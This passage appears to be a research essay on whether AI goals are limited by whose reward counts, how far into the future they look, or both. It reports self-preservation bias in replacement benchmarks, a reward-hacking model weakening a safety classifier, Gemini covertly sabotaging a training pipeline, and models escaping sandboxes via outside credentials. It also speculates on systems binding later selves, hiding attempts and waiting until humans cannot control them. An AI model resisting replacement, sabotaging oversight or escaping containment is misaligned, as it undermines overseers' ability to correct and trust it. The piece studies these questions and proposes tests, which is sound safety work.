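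*Persons as Voluntary Associations* (2007) takes the idea of a momentary self further with the example of Mini, a woman who doesn't identify with whoever will inhabit her body later. On the view it considers, stages of a life make up one person only if they choose to belong together, just as people with similar interests form a club only if they choose to join one. Mini therefore has no future of her own to neglect, so her indifference to what happens later is an unusual bias against other people rather than a bias about time.

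Of these arguments, this one comes closest to showing that the two limits are one property. But as with short-lived instances, it works only for selfish goals, because a momentary self could still want everyone to do well today. The other arguments don't try to show that a goal with only one limit is impossible. Parfit's criticism of a theory for requiring long-term concern for oneself would make little sense if nobody could have that concern.

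Being the same self may also be a matter of degree. LSE's *Should We Delay Gratification?* suggests that if we owe more to people we are close to, we may also owe more to the future selves we are close to, who are usually nearer in time. Suppose a system cares about its later versions in proportion to how much they resemble it, and each monthly update preserves 80% of the resemblance. It would then give the version 12 updates later a weight of 0.8¹², or about 0.07. The system would seem to discount the future, but this apparent impatience would disappear if developers stopped updating it.

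### Caring about everyone, but only for now

A near-term impersonal goal favors a particular time but no particular person, so critics can attack it from two sides, as they can the self-interest theory. An impartial critic will ask why pain next month should matter less than pain today. An egoist who cares only about the present will ask why a system that may ignore everyone's pain next month may not ignore other people's pain today. If a goal has to treat "I" and "now" alike, both the near-term impersonal goal and the self-interest theory fail.

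The objection doesn't apply to goals with a fixed deadline. The goal "as many stamps as possible before 1 January" doesn't contain the word "now", just as "as much reward as possible for instance 17" doesn't contain the word "I". We might still ask why that date or that instance matters, but neither goal involves treating "now" and "I" differently.

Some philosophers argue that a bias about time should extend to other people. *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* gives the example of Annie, who, like most of us, would prefer her painful dental operation to be in the past. Hare (2008), in *A puzzle about other-directed time-bias*, argues that we should want the same for others, and that being too selective about this is irrational. This preference is between past and future, so it makes no difference to a system that can affect only the future. But Sung, in *Time Bias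 and Altruism*, follows Hare in arguing that our attitudes to time should carry over to other people's interests, and defends the conclusion that we should care more about the well-being of distant strangers than about our own in the distant future. In the three favours, this would mean helping B today instead of oneself in 30 days, as a near-term impersonal system does.

Compensation creates a more serious problem for this kind of goal. Suppose an action gives ten people 1 point each today but takes 5 points from each of them next month. A near-term impersonal system will take the action, even though it leaves each person 4 points worse off. That is hard to defend as concern for those people. The problem doesn't arise if the goal is to have an empty complaints queue tonight, because that goal isn't about how anyone's life goes. So stopping at a horizon seems irrational mainly for goals about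 welfare.

### What reflection might do to a reward-seeker

Woodruff and Mallen speculate that reflection may favour systems that seek reward beyond the current episode. A system might notice that the line between episodes is arbitrary, feel empathy for other episodes, or become convinced in some other way that egoism is untenable.

Empathy and doubts about egoism would loosen the limit on whose reward counts, but a system that had given up egoism could still care only about the near future. The arbitrariness of episodes could loosen either limit or tighten both. A system that sees no good reason to stop at the end of an episode might extend its concern to all its instances or to next year, or it might decide that only the current action matters. Sidgwick's question raises the same difficulty, since someone who can't justify having only one limit could either drop it or adopt the other too.

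In essays for Redwood Research, Mallen gives two reasons why the goals of reward-seekers and similar systems may change as they think. First, long-term goals may prevail over short-term ones. If a system has mostly short-term goals and a few long-term ones, perhaps acquired by accident, only the long-term goals give it much reason to influence what it will want later. Second, ideas such as "reward" and "influence" don't apply well to unfamiliar situations. It isn't clear what a system that wants reward should do if it gains full control of the reward process, or could reach the stars.

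The point about unfamiliar situations concerns what the goal is about, so it applies equally to "my reward today" and "my reward over the next fifty years". The point about long-term goals concerns time, but it doesn't determine whose interests the surviving goal would serve. Mallen also cautions that changing a system's future goals has short-term effects too, so short-sighted motives, or a rule against becoming misaligned, might also lead the system to resist the change.

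Several things could prompt this reflection during deployment. Redwood Research suggests that a system that has always pursued reward might see strong evidence that nobody is training it any more, and have to work out what it wants instead. A very ambitious task could have a similar effect, as could covering up a mistake if the system then has to hide the cover-up too. Continued training during deployment makes reflection less likely, because "reward" keeps a clear meaning and behaviour has less room to drift.

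A new goal would then have to spread, and one instance acquiring it might be enough to start that. As an example of an odd trait spreading, Mallen cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. Many long-term goals give an instance a reason to recruit others.

A long horizon gives an instance a reason to preserve its goal for later, while an impersonal goal gives it a reason to pass the goal on to others. If a selfish instance persuades another to want "reward for me", it gains a rival. A near-term impersonal goal might therefore spread quickly through the instances working this afternoon, but none of them would have a reason to write it down for next week's instances. A long-term selfish goal might last for months in one instance's notes without that instance wanting any other to share it. If reflection and spreading favour goals that instances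 both preserve and pass on, a goal limited in only one way could be unstable, even though holding it is not irrational.

### Reasons to bind a later self

A system with a moving horizon also has a more direct reason to change its own goal, because its preferences can conflict from one day to the next. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* argues that such a system can still be rational in the economist's sense, which requires only that an agent's preferences be complete and consistent at the time of choice, and that the agent act on them. Two people who want different things can both be rational, and so can an agent's earlier and later selves, but the earlier self has a reason to control what the later one does.

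The paper's example uses a weight of 1/(1 + t) for a payment t days away, rather than a hard cutoff. On Tuesday, the system will choose between a payment of 16 that day and one of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, it values these at 8 and 10, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday, it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. To prevent this, on Monday it can change its weight to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday, the values are still 8 and 10, so it waits.

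The same method can turn a hard cutoff that moves with time into a fixed deadline. Suppose that on 1 January a system counts only the points it earns in the next 90 days, up to the end of March. By 1 March it will also count points from April and most of May, and may give up points in March to gain more then. Under the January goal that trade is a loss, because points after March are worth nothing. If the system rewrites its goal in January so that it still uses the same weights in March, its deadline stays at 31 March and gets closer every day.

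This kind of self-modification therefore makes the time limit stricter, whereas Mallen expects reflection to loosen it. The predictions differ because Mallen's systems start out giving some weight to the distant future, while this one gives it none. This system also doesn't care what its goal is after March, so it has no reason to prevent itself from acquiring a longer horizon then.

A system might not rewrite its goal even if it had a reason to. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* notes that the system's creators may have prevented this, that the system may dislike changing its goal, or that it may prefer to bind its later self in other ways, such as making that self less intelligent or giving it worse information, so that it defers to its earlier judgement. A system might also wait until humans can no longer control it, to avoid alarming anyone, but only if that time falls within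 its horizon. The paper also argues that a goal that emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But the number of possible ways of discounting doesn't establish how likely training is to produce each one.

A long-term selfish system that gives every future day full weight has no such conflict with its later self, as long as there is only one later self. Copying the system can create a conflict. Suppose a system is about to be copied and regards both future copies as itself, but each copy will care only about its own points. Each copy will be able to gain 1 point by making the other lose 5. Before the copying, the system counts each such act as a net loss of 4. After the copying, each copy counts its own act as a gain of 1, and if both act, each ends up 4 points worse off. The system therefore has a selfish reason, before it is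 copied, to make both copies care about their combined total. The copies would then have an impersonal goal, at least towards each other, with the same time horizon as before.

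## What tests of current models show about each limit

Evidence about current models comes from their stated preferences, role-play and behaviour. For example, a model can say it would help next year's model, act out that help in a part an experimenter has written, or actually help when doing so sets back its own work. Only behaviour that requires the model to give something up shows how much weight it gives to others or to the future. In the three favours, instance A had to give up a point to help B. If A had lost nothing by helping, it would have made the same choice whether it gave B a weight of 0.01 or 1.

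None of the studies below offered a model all three favours. Several made an offer similar to one of them, and which limit a study can detect depends on which favour its offer resembles.

### Reward, but for whom?

Some of the best behavioural evidence about what models pursue concerns reward. Højmark and colleagues measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. Models may not believe a claim about the grader if it only appears in their prompt, so the researchers instead trained them on invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks that presented the claim as fact.

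The basic experiment used two copies of a model trained on opposite facts. The first copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python code) and that OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, which do the same job in more lines. The second copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions. If the first does so in 90% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. Without the leadership's opposing preference, a model that aimed only to please users might write comprehensions because it assumed that users shared the grader's taste.

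The gap tended to grow over the o3 training run, while the model's preferences among the user, the developer and a fictional EU regulation stayed fairly flat. In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete the task. At a late checkpoint (a saved stage of the training run), whether the model kept this promise depended far more on what it thought the grader rewarded than it did at an early checkpoint. The method also distinguished OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from a version that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. The average gap was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the modified version.

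None of this behaviour resembles the three favours. A model that writes a comprehension expects a better grade for its current answer, which brings no later benefit and helps nobody else. It would have a reason to do this whether it wanted reward for itself today or reward for all its copies over the next fifty years. A model with a different goal might also do it, scoring well only to protect that goal. The definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use covers both seeking reward for its own sake and seeking it to protect another goal.

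OpenAI describes a similar difficulty with "metagaming", in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in its task. It may be hard to tell whether a model does this for the sake of reward or as a means to something else. In the two-weight formula, a large grader gap is evidence that the points u are partly reward, but it leaves a and d unknown.

### Acting for a later model

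The sabotage that Alex Meinke cited as mild evidence of concern for future instances comes from work Anthropic published in November 2025. During training on real production tasks, a model learned to reward hack, which means earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task as intended. When it then worked on a classifier for detecting reward hacking, it weakened the classifier. Nobody was going to use the classifier on the model's own episode, so weakening it could not protect the model's reward.

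If Meinke is right about the motive, the model was doing the third favour, for another instance later. But the model's character may instead have changed so broadly that it would sabotage safety research whoever benefited. According to Anthropic's summary, as quoted in the commentary *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*, misalignment rose sharply on all the evaluations Anthropic used to measure it when the model learned to reward hack. Nobody had trained or instructed the model to misbehave in those other ways.

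Changing which models would benefit from a weakened classifier would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could tell the model that they will use the classifier only on another company's models, or only on copies of itself running that afternoon. If it weakened the classifier just as often for the other company's models, a desire to make reward easier for its successors would be a poor explanation. If it weakened the classifier only for the copies running that afternoon, it would seem to care about other instances of itself but not about later ones.

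Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes other models that covertly sabotaged AI research because they objected to the experiment. One of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, undermined a training pipeline. This also affects a later model, but Gemini may have objected to taking part without caring what happens to that later model. When judging a model's motives, Anthropic's researchers treat its written reasoning cautiously and also look at what alternatives it had and how its behaviour changed in similar versions of the task.

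#### Thinking about the next update

A model that expects its actions to become training data can also affect later models through its own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published with the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasons about this effect. They call this "update-aware reasoning". They noticed it while reading transcripts from standard evaluations. They had not tried to elicit it, and the tasks didn't mention training or future models.

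GLM-5.3 sometimes considers that a misaligned action could be reinforced and so become more likely later. This is compatible with regarding the later model as somebody else. At other times it considers what kind of agent it wants to be in future situations, which treats the later model as itself, so behaving well now would benefit its own later self. In both cases the model is considering consequences beyond its episode, so this is evidence about its time horizon but very little about whether it is selfish.

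Even the evidence about the horizon is limited. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match its final action well. GLM-5.3 also seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted. A model with those goals would usually behave well in the episode anyway, so its good behaviour doesn't show that reasoning about training affected it.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If they are right, a model that first reasoned about how to score well on the current task later began to reason about how the score would affect the model itself. Training would then have led it to consider what happens after the episode, but not necessarily to care about it.

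Reasoning of this kind could even lead a model to give an answer it thinks is wrong. Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but that its trainers expect another. If it says what it believes, a low score might make it less honest in future. It might therefore give the expected answer to protect its honesty.

But the expected answer would also earn the reward, so a system that cared about nothing beyond the episode would choose it too, and the choice wouldn't show whether the model had either limit. To separate the motives, developers could truthfully tell the model that they will score its answer but won't train on it. A model that had given the expected answer only to keep training from changing its honesty could then safely say what it believed, while a model that wanted the score would still give the expected answer.

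### Giving way to a better model

Experiments on replacing AI systems test more directly whether a model favours itself. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, presented 23 models with 1,000 decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another. Each decision came with scores on three to five standard benchmarks, and the proposed replacement scored higher on average, by up to 5 percentage points.

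Every model made each decision twice, once as the system already in use and once as the candidate to replace it. A model that judged only by the scores would make the same recommendation both times. The "self-preservation rate" is the share of decisions in which a model recommended keeping the system in use when the model had that role, and switching to the candidate when the model was the candidate.

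The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 77.7% for a version of xAI's Grok 4 without extended reasoning, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the scores were close, models given the role of the old system often cited drawbacks of switching that they dismissed when given the role of the candidate.

Random answers can't easily explain this. A model that chose at random between the two options would have a self-preservation rate of 25%, but it would also argue against itself in both roles in another 25% of decisions. Migliarini and colleagues found that this opposite pattern was extremely rare. They also asked the models to judge as outsiders. These verdicts mostly matched the ones the models gave as candidates, so most of the inconsistency came from models resisting replacement when they played the old system.

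Giving way to a better system is similar to doing another instance a favour today, so the benchmark could reveal whether a model cares only about itself. The benchmark doesn't vary when the replacement happens, so it can't show whether the model cares only about the near future.

It is also a form of role-play, since the prompt specifies which system the model is. A lawyer hired by each side in turn would also argue opposite cases without wanting either to win. Migliarini and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't reveal underlying motives. They also varied the prompt for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering. The table shows some of the resulting self-preservation rates, in percent.

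| What the prompt added | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6 | 33.2 |
| A mention of a competitor | 81.4 | 38.9 |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9 | 16.7 |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7 | 19.7 |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1 | 3.2 |

Migliarini and colleagues conclude from the third row that models resist a break in identity, and resist less when the successor is a continuation of themselves. That would fit a selfish system that counts later versions as itself. But a fine-tuned version of the old system is also likely to be easier to install, which gives even an impartial judge less reason to keep the old one. The reasoning version's fall of 16.5 points is weak evidence because its baseline had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. The standard version's smaller fall is more reliable, since its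 baseline varied by only about 2 points.

The last row can also be read in two ways. Migliarini and colleagues emphasize that the standard version still resisted in about a third of decisions after an explicit instruction to accept replacement. But the instruction also cut its resistance by more than half, as we would expect if much of that resistance came from playing the assigned part.

A more realistic version of the test used the models' real names and benchmark results. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose to be replaced by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger profile. This could mean that Gemini counts its model family as itself. The preference could also come from loyalty to a company or from what Gemini had learned about product lines. Migliarini and colleagues say they can't tell from their data where the favouritism comes from.

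Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores, in 51% to 100% of trials. A system that wanted the best result for everyone would have turned down the weaker challengers, so the model's very low self-preservation rate may reflect a habit of deferring.

#### The self that the prompt suggests

How a model responds to being replaced also depends on what it identifies as. According to *The Artificial Self* (2026), telling a model to adopt a different identity can change its actions as much as giving it a different goal. Possible identities include a single conversation, the weights, a character, a line of successive models and all the instances running at once. Hao and Ho's multiple-choice experiments also support this link between identity and behavior.

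Some of the most dramatic hostile behaviour comes from tests in which a model learns that its successor will replace its weights. *The Artificial Self* points out that such tests present losing the weights as something like death, whereas to a model that identifies with its whole model family, it is more like growing older. Two equally selfish models could therefore respond in opposite ways.

A model that identifies with its character might try, for its own benefit, to get its conversations into the next generation's training data. A researcher might mistake this for generosity towards a later model, or for the update-aware reasoning in GLM-5.3. A model's description of its own nature can also shift with the assumptions of whoever is talking to it, so researchers may partly create the self that they mean to test.

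### Sooner or later

There is less direct evidence about models' horizons. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues inferred how models discount the future from their choices between sums of money at different times. A hyperbolic curve fitted the choices of GPT-4o, a now well-outdated OpenAI model, better than an exponential one. A hyperbolic weight falls steeply at first and then levels off, like the 1/(1 + t) weight in the earlier example of time-inconsistent preferences. It never reaches zero, so these choices don't suggest a hard cutoff.

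GPT-4o's answers are only stated preferences, however. The model had no use for the money and didn't have to wait for it. If the money had been worth something to the model, the choice would have resembled doing a favour for its later self. People tend to discount hyperbolically, and a model that has learned from human text may answer as a person would, so the curve may describe what the model learned about people's patience.

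Monitoring models in use also provides evidence. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic discusses incidents that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. In these incidents, the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal, and monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. These findings fit a model with a short horizon, but they also fit one with distant goals that had no good opportunity to advance them or that successfully hid its attempts to do so.

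Experiments with tempting shortcuts have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what they can reach. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Escaping helped a model finish its task immediately, which could serve any of the four goal types, so the lower rate doesn't show how far into the future either model's goals extend.

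Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, discussed this ambiguity in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. Schoen doubts that recent incidents come from models scheming coherently over long periods, and thinks current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval. But a model with a real long-term objective could behave just like one exploiting a test. Schoen expects this ambiguity to become the central problem as developers train models on much longer tasks. Such training would also lengthen the training episode, so even a system that cared only about reward within the episode might have to plan far ahead.

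### Varying who benefits and when

A better test would vary the beneficiary and the delay independently. Suppose an instance has just enough time to answer 100 questions worth a point each. It can skip one question to write a hint that will be worth 5 points on a second set of questions. The hint goes either to the same instance or to another one, and the second set comes either later today or in 30 days. All four combinations involve the same task and the same sacrifice of 1 point.

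Three of these offers are the favours, and the fourth, a hint for oneself today, is a control. A model with any of the four goal types should accept the control, because it gives up 1 point and gains 5 within its horizon. If a model refuses, it may not be trying to earn points or may not understand the offer, so its other refusals are not evidence about either limit.

Researchers can learn more by varying the value of the hint to find the smallest gain that the model will accept. The model should give up 1 point for a gain of g points when g × a × d is greater than 1, where a is its weight on the recipient and d is its weight on the delay. The table shows the gain that each type requires, if the near-term types have a horizon of one day.

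| Goal type | Itself, today | Another instance, today | Itself, in 30 days | Another instance, in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term self-indexed | More than 1 | No gain is enough | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |
| Near-term impersonal | More than 1 | More than 1 | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |
| Long-term self-indexed | More than 1 | No gain is enough | More than 1 | No gain is enough |
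| Long-term impersonal | More than 1 | More than 1 | More than 1 | More than 1 |

Real models may well fall between these types, in which case the four offers can be used to test the formula. Suppose a model requires 2 points to help another instance today, which implies a weight of 0.5 on that instance, and 4 points to help itself in 30 days, which implies a weight of 0.25 on that delay. If the formula holds, the model should require 2 × 4 = 8 points to help another instance in 30 days. If it helps for only 3 points, the two weights don't just multiply. It might care more about next month's models than about those running now.

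"Itself" and "another instance" need careful definition. To keep the same instance for 30 days, researchers could save the whole conversation and resume it a month later. The other instance could be a fresh copy of the same model and, in separate trials, a model from another developer. A model that helps its copies but not the other developer's model may have a wide self, which includes its copies, or a goal that is impersonal only among copies. Both explanations give the same weights in the formula and predict the same choices here, so researchers would need another way to find out whether the model's self includes its copies.

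The recipient should have no decision to make, and the model should know this. Otherwise a selfish model might help because it hopes for help in return, or because it expects a copy that reasons the same way to be equally generous. Researchers also shouldn't train on the answers, since a model with a long-term goal might then choose whatever it thought would protect that goal.

Distrust is a harder problem. A model that cares fully about next month but sees only a 25% chance of getting the hint will require 4 points, the same as a model that believes the promise and gives next month a weight of 0.25. Researchers could reduce the effect of distrust by making today's hints equally uncertain, for instance by delivering every hint with a known probability of one-half. They would also have to keep their promises, which means waiting the full 30 days.

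The model may also realize that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, said they suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the replacement experiments, adding the sentence "This is an evaluation" lowered the reasoning version's self-preservation rate by 13.5 points. A reward-seeker that cared only about its own grade might still help other instances in every trial if it thought the evaluators admired generosity, and its goals would then look impersonal.

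Researchers could partly test for these limits with the method Højmark and colleagues used to instil beliefs. They could train one copy of a model on documents saying that list comprehensions earn reward for the instance that writes them, while for-loops earn an equal reward for another instance running at the same time. A second copy would learn the reverse. If both copies wrote in whichever style rewarded the writer, that would be evidence of a self-indexed goal. If neither belief changed how they wrote, they might value both rewards equally or value neither, so the researchers would first have to confirm that the model responds to reward at all. To test how far ahead the model's goals extend, a second pair of copies could learn that one style earns the writer a reward now and the other earns it the same reward in 30 days, with the styles swapped between copies. This would avoid an explicit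 offer, which might make the model suspicious.
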